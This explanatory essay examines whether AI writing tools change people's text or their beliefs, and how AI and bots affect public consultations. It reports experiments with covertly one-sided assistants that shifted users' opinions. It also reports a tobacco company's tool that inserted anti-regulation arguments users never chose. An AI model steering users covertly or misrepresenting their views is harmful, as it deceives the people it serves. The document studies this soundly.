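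Bans and outages, by contrast, reduce AI use. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023, after an order from the country's data protection authority. If AI revision had been making Italian writing more neutral, the neutral share should have fallen during the ban and recovered afterwards, a pattern that few other events would produce. But some people would have found another tool or waited to write, and the test needs a lot of text. In the toll example, if an outage cut AI use from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 12,000 letters written during the outage and another 12,000 written outside it to detect the change reliably.

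Bans by individual communities last longer. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) compares art forums that prohibit AI images with forums that have no such rule. Researchers could make a similar comparison for text, but communities choose their own rules, and those that ban AI may have had more AI writing beforehand or may attract members with different opinions. Data from well before each ban would show whether the forums were already diverging.

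## Telling rewritten text from changed beliefs

Suppose letters about the toll have become more neutral, and researchers have ruled out news events, platform changes and new writers. Either chatbots softened the letters' wording while the writers' opinions stayed the same, or the writers changed their minds.

Rewritten text can also lead to changed beliefs. For example, a resident writes "I oppose the toll" in a letter, a chatbot changes this to "the toll has costs and benefits", and the resident sends the letter. The resident still opposes the toll when the letter is published, but becomes undecided after a few weeks of defending it to neighbors.

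### Writing with a one-sided assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) measured both what participants wrote and what they believed. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A randomly chosen third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word. For half of this group, the researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. Participants then took an opinion survey, and 500 other people labeled the opinion in each sentence of their replies.

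People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The posts moved by about 0.5 standard deviations in both cases, while survey answers moved by about 0.2. In the survey, 45 percent of people with the favorable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 percent of the control group.

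The text score averages several sentences, while the survey result rests on one question. A noisier measure gives a smaller effect in standard deviations even if the real change is the same, so beliefs did not necessarily move less than half as far as the text.

Haste explains only part of the shift in the text. On a scale from −1 to 1, posts shifted by 0.38 among participants who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who spent four to six minutes. Participants also wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant.

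Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10 percent of those who agreed with the assistant and 30 percent of those who disagreed with it said its suggestions were unbalanced. The slant was stronger than in most real writing tools, since 86 percent of the model's complete sentences supported its assigned side. The researchers didn't test whether the change in opinion lasted.

### Opinions that move without accepted text

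Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, ran two further experiments, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. On a five-point scale, people who saw AI suggestions favoring the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone.

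About 30 percent of the people who saw suggestions accepted none, yet their opinions shifted too. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none started out further from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more convincing.

Their essays contain no AI text, so a word count or detector would correctly treat them as human. In the stance equation, any change in these essays belongs to h − h₀, the change in what people would have written unaided. An analyst who counts only α(Th − h), the effect of AI revision, as AI's influence would miss this change.

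A third group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less. So reading the arguments can change opinions even when no text is accepted, but it doesn't explain the whole effect. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people who had written with a one-sided assistant, using replays of their sessions, and analyzed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often arrived before writers had worked out what they thought, so the writers developed the AI's ideas instead of their own, while feeling fully in control. Essays were more likely to cover a topic if the AI had suggested it, even after the researchers accounted for copied text. That link may partly reflect the writers' influence on the AI, since it was continuing what they had begun.

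In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, felon voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's position, and the control group didn't move. Warning people about the bias beforehand made no difference, and neither did telling them afterwards (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*). These experiments measured only short-term effects.

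### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for a month before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

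| Shift toward the side the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point figure has a 95 percent interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true value could be zero. The covert effect on the full three-question scale was barely statistically significant.

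Covert influence can be stronger than this. The autocomplete suggestions in the standardized testing experiment shifted opinions roughly as much as the open conversation did, although most people didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. But everyone in that experiment was writing about the topic, while the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw it mentioned. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a letter about the toll is more like the people in the autocomplete experiment.

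Even among people who received a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, so rarity doesn't explain everything. Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but measured the effects of some covert arguments weeks later. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening in the final day, the covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's behavior determined who was in that group.

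Participants were slightly more likely to call the covert chatbot biased than the ordinary one, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

Nobody knows how long either effect lasted. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same platform, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that praised it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

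*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but never made them more confident. This makes letters harder to interpret, because a person who has become less sure about the toll will probably write a more hedged letter, which looks just like one that a chatbot has softened.

### What each explanation predicts

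The explanations make different predictions about what the same authors write, say and do elsewhere.

| Evidence from the same authors | Rewriting only | Rewriting that the author later adopts | Belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-modified letters | Shift | Shift | Shift |
| Unaided letters | No shift | Shift appears later | Shift |
| Letters after they lose the tool | Shift ends at once | Part of the shift remains | Shift remains, but may fade |
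| Surveys, votes and unscripted speech | No shift | Shift appears later | Shift |

### Unaided writing

Newspapers and forums that identify their authors hold both AI-modified and unaided texts by the same people. Experiments can also record what people think before the AI responds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. Switching is like accepting an AI's revision, while a drift in people's first answers over many rounds would show that their own judgment had changed. The study found that using the biased AI made people more biased. A writing experiment could ask for an unaided letter in every round.

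Archives can mislead if people use AI only on topics they care little about. Suppose a resident has a chatbot write her letters about potholes but writes her letters about a toll herself. If the chatbot changes her mind about potholes, none of her unaided letters will show it, because they are all about the toll, on which her views are firm. An analyst who sees no change in those letters will wrongly conclude that AI changed only her text, not her beliefs. The analyst should compare aided and unaided letters on the same topic, or randomly assign which topics people write about with AI.

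Röttger and colleagues assigned topics at random, but the writers rated the importance of their topics at a median of 65 out of 100. The distortions remained when the researchers excluded topics that writers rated below 50 for importance, knowledge or confidence, so rewriting also affects topics people care about. But the writers composed their unaided paragraphs before seeing the AI versions, so the experiment can't show whether their beliefs changed afterwards.

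Detector errors can also cause the opposite mistake, making rewritten text look like changed beliefs. In the earlier example, nobody has changed their mind, but 2,000 of the 10,000 letters are AI-modified, and 35 percent of those are neutral, compared with 20 percent of the unaided ones. Suppose a detector misses 60 percent of the AI-modified letters because the polishing was light, and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. Of the letters it passes as unaided, 22 percent will be neutral. The 2-point difference comes from the AI-modified letters the detector missed, but it could be mistaken for belief change.

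Beliefs can also change without affecting what people write. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. The models could both raise and lower belief. But when participants wrote mock social media posts, the models that had argued against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while those that had argued for it had little. Perhaps people hesitate to promote a conspiracy theory in public even when they find it more plausible. An archive of posts would miss that kind of belief change.

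### Losing the tool

Outages and bans, such as Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023, show what people write without the tool. If AI only changed their text and not their beliefs, the shift in the values they express should disappear as soon as they write unaided.

A later decline is harder to interpret, because the effects of persuasion also fade. In Velez and colleagues' test with social media, 40 percent of the effect disappeared in three weeks. By the end of a month-long ban, rewriting and belief change could look much the same. They are easier to tell apart in the first few days, but that period also has the fewest letters.

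### Surveys, votes and speech

Polls on many political questions began before ChatGPT, but they may be too small to detect a change. Suppose a fifth of letter writers use an assistant as one-sided as the favorable one in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, and it raises their support for the toll by 10 percentage points. Support among all letter writers would then rise by 2 points. To detect a rise from 35 to 37 percent, researchers would need about 9,000 respondents in each of two separate polls. They would need fewer if they surveyed the same people twice.

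For the same reason, a lack of visible effects is weak evidence against small ones. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, despite the large effects within them. That makes dramatic changes in belief less likely, but a 2-point shift would be easy to miss.

Polls of the general public can also shift without any change in the writers' beliefs. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs to 8,798 additional readers and found that AI writing was more persuasive when it distorted the writer's views more. Rewritten letters could therefore change readers' minds about the toll without changing the writers' own. To test whether writers' beliefs have changed, researchers have to survey the writers themselves, as in the 2021 study that matched survey answers to Twitter accounts.

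Votes have the same problem, and secret ballots can't be matched to letters. Legislators' votes can usually be matched to their writing, because the votes are public and legislators publish statements and newsletters. If their statements became more moderate but their votes did not, rewriting would be a plausible explanation. But party discipline can also keep legislators voting the same way after they change their minds.

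Persuasion by AI can affect what people do. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But a donation doesn't prove a lasting change of belief, since people may give because the request was made skillfully.

Recordings of council meetings, interviews and podcasts capture what named people say aloud. Speakers may read out remarks that a chatbot drafted, so unscripted answers are better evidence than prepared statements. Adopting AI vocabulary in speech is not evidence of a change in beliefs, because someone can start saying "delve" and still oppose the same policies.

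### Why the cause matters if the letters are the same

One could argue that the distinction makes no practical difference. Whether AI rewrote the letters or changed the writers' beliefs, a council that reads the letters sees fewer objections and may keep the toll as a result.

That is true of the immediate harm, but the remedies differ. If chatbots only rewrite letters, the newspaper can ask each author to tick "for", "neutral" or "against" and print the answer beside the letter. If authors have changed their minds, their answers will reflect their new opinions, so printing them won't correct anything. People who object to that influence would have to examine the chatbot itself. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that repeatedly send chatbots the same prompts and check whether the answers become more political. There may be nothing to fix if a chatbot persuaded authors openly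 and with accurate arguments.

Warnings don't seem to help in either case. In the second autocomplete experiment, they didn't protect writers' opinions from the AI's influence. Röttger and colleagues recruited 669 new writers and told a random subset how AI tends to distort text. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own.

The newspaper should ask authors for their opinion before they read the chatbot's version, because an author who ticks the box afterwards may already have moved toward it. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking for opinions before the writing task because stating a view might make people stick to it. That effect would have interfered with their experiment, but a newspaper might welcome it.

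## AI-written submissions in public consultations

A government that invites anyone to comment online on a planned law often can't tell whether a submission comes from a real person, let alone what that person believes. A newspaper, by contrast, can ask its correspondents for their views.

### How consultations work

In a public consultation, a government publishes a proposal and asks for views before deciding. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) describes one that ran for eight weeks in late 2023. It combined tick-box questions with 27 optional text boxes of up to 300 words each. Officials counted the tick-box answers and sorted the written ones into themes.

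In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a US federal agency must give notice of a proposed rule, take public comments, and publish a final rule that responds to all the significant ones, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The proposal, the comments and the final rule together make up a docket.

Neither procedure is a vote, so a million comments that only state an objection need not change a rule, though a single comment that points out a technical mistake can. Campaigners and reporters still often quote comment totals as a measure of public opinion.

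Consultation responses are a poor measure of public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. In the UK consultation, people aged 75 or over made up 2.4 percent of individual respondents but 8.7 percent of the population. Analysts could give older respondents more weight, but they can't correct for respondents usually caring more about the issue than people who don't respond.

Organized campaigns also supplied much of the text long before ChatGPT. *Public Pressure* finds that most comments in US rulemaking come from such campaigns and are more like petition signatures than individual letters. Davey (2023) reports in *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* that 26 percent of individual responses to a 2023 Australian consultation on vaping contained text from an industry template. The largest known case is the US Federal Communications Commission's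 2017 docket on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. The docket drew nearly 23 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that at least 18 million were not authentic, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation*.

Templates can distort estimates based on word counts. Suppose a marker word normally appears in 1 percent of comments, and a campaigner who has never used a chatbot puts it in a template. If 1,000 people send the template and 1,000 others write their own comments, the word appears in about 50 percent of all comments. The excess vocabulary method would give an estimate that at least 49 percent of the comments were AI-modified, when none were. Analysts therefore need to group near-identical comments and count each group once before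 estimating AI use from word frequencies.

### The UK vaping consultation

The UK consultation received 118,756 responses. The Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots, or automated programs, had submitted 90,835 of them (76 percent), and analyzed only the other 27,921. Of the remaining respondents who answered the question on disposable vapes, 79.6 percent wanted restrictions and 18 percent did not.

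In October 2026, Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the flagged responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*, based on the government's reports and a freedom of information request. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report that quotes the study at length, every flagged response contained only multiple-choice answers. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore calculate that if the department had counted every response, 81.3 percent would have appeared to oppose restrictions. Support would have been about 18 percent instead of 79.6 percent.

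The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls this the first peer-reviewed evidence of such interference in a formal public health consultation. The *Guardian* described the responses as the work of AI bots, but the study doesn't identify the technology. It is not evidence that anyone used a language model, since a simple script could have ticked three boxes 90,000 times. The responses contained no text, so word-based estimators and AI detectors could not have caught them.

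The department relied on other evidence. The flagged responses did not fit the path a person follows when filling in the form by hand, and a response that nobody could produce by clicking through the form is strong evidence of a program. Many of the responses were also duplicates, and they arrived rapidly from a small number of IP addresses. Duplication alone would be weak evidence, since thousands of real people could give the same three answers.

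Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification. The department has not disclosed its exact methods, and it refused to release metadata about the responses. Maani and Gilmore also could not say who sent the responses, although they think the scale and uniformity suggest a coordinated campaign.

Supporters of restrictions would still be in the majority even if the department had made fairly large errors in flagging automated responses. Among the responses it kept, supporters outnumbered opponents by about 17,000, so nearly a fifth of the flagged responses would have to be genuine objections to produce a tie. The percentage in support is less certain, because the department removed only responses that were "unambiguously" automated. If it caught 98 percent of the automated responses, about 1,900 remained in the count, and true support among respondents was about 85 percent.

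### Measured AI use in dockets

A few groups have run AI detectors on submissions that do contain text. The table shows the raw detector counts, uncorrected for errors.

| Docket | Submissions checked | Flagged as AI |
|---|---|---|
| Two US communications proceedings | 144 | 2 fully AI-generated; 11 more with some AI text |
| US student aid, 2025 | 707 | 30% "likely AI" |
| EU tobacco rules, 2026 | More than 65,000 | 35% fully AI-generated |

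The first row comes from the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, which used Pangram's detector. The two proceedings, on telephone networks and satellite licensing, attracted mainly companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. The analysis covered only 144 comments, so the 95 percent interval for the fully AI-generated share is wide, from about 0.2 to 5 percent. The institute cautions that mass campaigns are more likely in high-profile dockets.

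A filing by the satellite company Embratel TVSAT shows why giving a whole document a single label can mislead. The detector found almost no AI text in the opening sections, which cover the company's background and its position on foreign ownership. Later sections, including a numbered list of proposals on reporting satellite positions, mostly scored above 50 percent. The institute interprets this to mean that lawyers wrote the core of the argument and used AI for the more routine parts.

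The student aid figure comes from Originality.ai, which sells the detector it used. In *30% of Public Feedback on Higher Education Act Changes (Student Financial Aid)* (Lambert, 2026), the company left out comments of fewer than 100 words, which reduced the sample from 1,124 comments to 707. If none of the excluded comments involved AI, the share for the whole docket would be 19 percent. The analysis also suggests that AI comments cluster in the themes that matter most to policy, because 84 percent of them mentioned eligibility for aid. But it gives no comparable figure for human comments, so eligibility may have been a common topic in both groups. The AI comments were also longer (250 words against 185 on average), which gave them more chances to match a keyword.

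Depending on the docket, about 1 to 35 percent of submissions were fully or likely AI-written. These figures can't be compared directly with the 17.7 percent for US consumer complaints, which is a share of text. AI text was rare in dockets where specialists filed technical arguments, and common where members of the public wrote in or a company gave them a writing tool.

### The Philip Morris writing tool

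The EU figure comes from by far the largest check, and it mostly reflects a single campaign. The European Commission received more than 80,000 responses to its consultation on revising tobacco rules, while 97 percent of such consultations draw fewer than 1,000. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it 'rigged' the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) describes an investigation by the Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS, which ran responses from 15 countries through Pangram's detector. The AI share was 71 percent among the 786 Dutch responses.

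Posters in tobacco shops carried a code that led customers to an AI tool run by Philip Morris. Users answered a few questions and chose from eleven "important aspects" of the issue, only one of which favored stricter rules, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026). The tool then wrote a first-person response for them to send to the European Commission. In at least 50 cases, it added arguments against regulation that the user had not selected. The committee campaigns against smoking, but its account matches a complaint by Dutch lung specialists. According to DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* (2026), they said the tool helped opponents of regulation build their case and offered nothing to supporters.

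Philip Morris replied that users kept full control, since they could edit the text and decide whether to send it. It accused anti-tobacco lobbyists of trying to discredit thousands of citizens who took part.

Both sides could be right about different submissions. Many people who scan a poster in a tobacco shop already oppose stricter rules, and for them the tool put an existing opinion into words. But if someone objected only to a ban on flavors and sent a letter that also defended nicotine pouches and cigarette advertising, they would appear to hold opinions they had never expressed. The 35 percent figure doesn't measure how often that happened. To find out, researchers would need the users' selections as well as the finished letters, the same pairing of inputs and outputs that a stance transition matrix requires.

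The number of responses in the campaign can't be attributed to AI alone. According to the National Committee Against Smoking, the previous revision of the tobacco directive also drew an unusually large number of responses, and the industry used ready-made responses then too. AI makes such responses look less alike, so they are harder to recognize as part of a campaign.

Other companies have used the same approach. In *Motie van het lid Synhaeve c.s*, the Dutch MP Synhaeve (2026) named British American Tobacco as having a similar tool. The Dutch advertising watchdog reprimanded Philip Morris, but for breaking a ban on tobacco advertising, according to DutchNews' *Philip Morris rebuked over AI campaign against EU tobacco rules*. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses.

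### Borrowed names and an inflated counter

Philip Morris's users chose to send their letters, but clean energy advocates in Ohio fear that agencies will keep receiving comments in the names of people who never authorized them or don't exist, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a digest of environmental news. The suspect comments promote fossil fuels and attack renewable energy. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that campaigns on energy projects often use automation and AI to generate comments, and that some agencies are considering systems to screen out AI text.

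Such screening would miss a forged comment written by a person and flag one from a real resident who used a chatbot to fix their grammar. The Ohio comments are fraudulent because they were submitted under false names, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Until September 2026, people could inflate the comment count on a US docket without using false names. On regulations.gov, the government's main site for comments, anyone who attached a file could say that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to its public count. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, where the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

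Reporters relied on the flawed counter, citing about 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grant rules when the site had posted only 164,654. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4 and relabeled the count six days later. It did not correct the old totals, so a maintenance order for one Airbus model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that someone inflated the number received, but they can't think of another explanation.

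A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an ordinary explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Its docket on which waters federal law protects lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted, and 47 of the posted records represent mass campaigns.

Posting only one copy of a duplicated letter can greatly change an estimate of AI use. Suppose an agency receives 2,000 individual letters, all written without AI, and 100,000 copies of a letter that a chatbot wrote. If the agency posts one copy, AI-written letters make up 0.05 percent of the posted documents but 98 percent of the submissions. Estimates of stance have the same problem, so researchers who download a docket need to know how many submissions each document represents.

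### Model-written feedback on proposed rules

*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence of how public comments on proposed rules would change if more people asked a chatbot what to write. It covers 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations from 2016 to 2026, across 44 agencies. It uses language models to extract 13.6 million separate claims from the comments and match them with the parts of each rule they discuss.

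The comments appear to influence the final rules. When an agency added a new provision, it took wording directly from 26 percent of the comments matched to that provision and paraphrased another 32 percent. For modified provisions, the figures were about 11 and 12 percent. A match doesn't prove that the comment caused the change, since several commenters, or the agency's own staff, may have had the same idea.

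Spangher and colleagues benchmarked models by giving them a proposed rule and asking how it should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback aligned with human comments. The models criticized proposals broadly but in general terms, with fewer citations and less personal experience than people offered. Most models' feedback overlapped more with comments from government than with those from any other group, matching up to 68 percent of their claims. It overlapped least with comments from labor unions, matching as little as 26 percent. Asking the models to write as particular kinds of people did not remove the skew.

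The 68 and 26 percent figures are the extremes across the models tested, so the gap for a typical model may be smaller. Another model judged whether two claims matched. People who judged 52 of the same pairs without seeing the model's answers reached the same answer 87 percent of the time.

Suppose 30 percent of comments written without AI contain an argument typical of unions, such as that a rule would leave too few staff on a night shift, but only 10 percent of model-composed comments do. If models compose a fifth of all comments, the share containing the argument falls from 30 to 26 percent. This changes the views expressed in the docket even if every commenter cares about staffing as much as before.

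The size of any real-world effect depends on how people use the models. The benchmark gives a model only the proposal, as when a resident asks it to "write a comment on this rule". It doesn't test revision, as when a nurse pastes in her own account of a night shift and asks for better English. The earlier experiments on posts showed that a model's own opinions only loosely predict how it revises other people's text.

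In principle, losing a few repetitions of an argument shouldn't matter in rulemaking, because an agency has to answer a significant argument even if only one person makes it. A union will also usually submit its own comment. The greater risk is losing details that only a few people know, because a model given only the proposal can't supply them.

In practice, repetition may still influence agencies, especially if they use AI to read the comments. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven federal agencies already report using AI tools to analyze comments. AEI's *AI generated regulation not ready for prime time yet* compares a language model's draft rule with the Department of Transportation's actual rule. The model's recommendations depended too much on how many commenters took a position and too little on their evidence. If one model writes thousands of similar comments and another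 favors positions with more comments, the first model's skew could affect the final rule.

### Who benefits from AI help

AI could also help people who have been left out of consultations take part. Writing a comment that an agency takes seriously often means reading a long legal document and arguing in its terms, which favors lawyers and lobbyists.

In *Whose Voice Counts?*, Arsenault and Kreps (2026) ran a survey experiment in which people drafted public comments with and without a language model. The model made writing significantly easier and raised the comments' quality ratings at every level of education. But it did not help people understand the policy, and education remained the strongest predictor of their understanding.

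AI can help less-educated people even if it raises everyone's ratings equally. Suppose officials closely read only the comments they would rate at least 60 out of 100, and comments average 50 for people without a degree and 70 for graduates. If AI adds 15 points to both averages, the gap between the groups stays the same, but the average comment by someone without a degree now gets a close reading too.

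The result for understanding is more worrying because people who don't fully understand a proposal are less able to notice when a chatbot has weakened their objection or aimed it at the wrong provision. Their comment may then get more attention while representing their views less accurately. The experiment measured ease, quality and comprehension, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Three kinds of AI-assisted submission

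An "AI-written comment" can be a letter from a real person who had AI help, one of many versions of a campaign's message, or a letter attributed to an invented person. These cases call for different treatment, and no single signal identifies all three.

| Signal | Real person helped by AI | Campaign varying one message | Invented person or borrowed name |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI detector | May flag the text | May flag the text | Useless if the text is human or missing |
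| Near-duplicates | Usually few | Same arguments in different words | Often many, unless the sender varies them |
| Identity check | The person confirms sending it | The people confirm, but may not know the wording | The named person denies it or can't be found |
| Timing | Spread over the period | Bursts after emails or posters | Bursts, often from few connections |
| How to count it | One person's view | One argument with a number of signatures | Not as anyone's opinion |

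A submission from a person who used AI and agrees with the result should count like any other. Mark Febrizio, who researches regulation, told Marketplace in *Could AI be used to sway federal rule-making?* (2023) that using AI to write a comment is "not necessarily wrong", especially when the person or organization agrees with it. The stance mixture equation describes only these submissions, because it assumes that every text would have existed without AI.

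Campaigns are harder to recognize now that AI can reword each copy of a letter. Spangher and colleagues group near-identical comments with an algorithm called MinHash, which compares short sequences of words or characters. If the sequences are five words long, changing every fifth word of a letter leaves no sequence intact. Comparing meanings instead would find more of the reworded copies, but it would also group comments from residents who separately asked the same chatbot for the same kind of objection. Shared links, bursts of submissions and the campaign's own website can help distinguish a campaign from these separate comments. The signatures on a campaign's letters are still informative because they come from real people, but rewording an argument many times adds no evidence for it.

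When a submission comes from an invented person, the agency should give no weight to the opinion in it. A factual point in the submission may still be correct, and the agency can check it without knowing who sent it. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, recommends changing the rules so that agencies may disregard submissions that bots send fraudulently.

Stricter checks, such as puzzles that block bots and limits on how many responses can come from one connection, also block some real people, including those who share a library computer. Determined senders can get around both measures. Andreu Perez, Jensen and colleagues write in *Public Segmentation and the Impact of AI Use in E-Rulemaking* that using AI to help remove comments could make the whole process seem less legitimate.

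Filtering out everything that looks AI-written can make a count worse. Suppose the council in the toll example receives 1,000 submissions. Residents writing independently send 400, half for the toll and half against. A motorists' club uses AI to produce 300 versions of one objection for its members to send. A script submits another 300 objections from invented people, each with a ticked box and no text. Overall, 80 percent of submissions oppose the toll.

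Suppose that 100 of the independent supporters and 40 of the independent opponents used a chatbot, and the council discards everything its perfect AI detector flags. That removes those 140 residents and the whole club, but none of the invented people. The council is left with 560 submissions, of which 82 percent oppose the toll. If it had removed the invented people and reported the club's members separately, it would have found that the independent writers were evenly split and that 300 real people had backed one objection.

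Removing invented people requires contacting some of the named senders. Suppose the council writes to 400 randomly chosen senders in a new consultation, 200 reply, and 20 of those deny sending anything. At least 5 percent of the 400 submissions are then fraudulent. If everyone who didn't reply is also invented, the figure is 55 percent. The true figure is probably well below that, because many real people ignore letters from the council. Only more replies, or records such as the connection each submission came from, can narrow the range. Outside researchers rarely have those records, as Maani and Gilmore found when the health department refused to release them.
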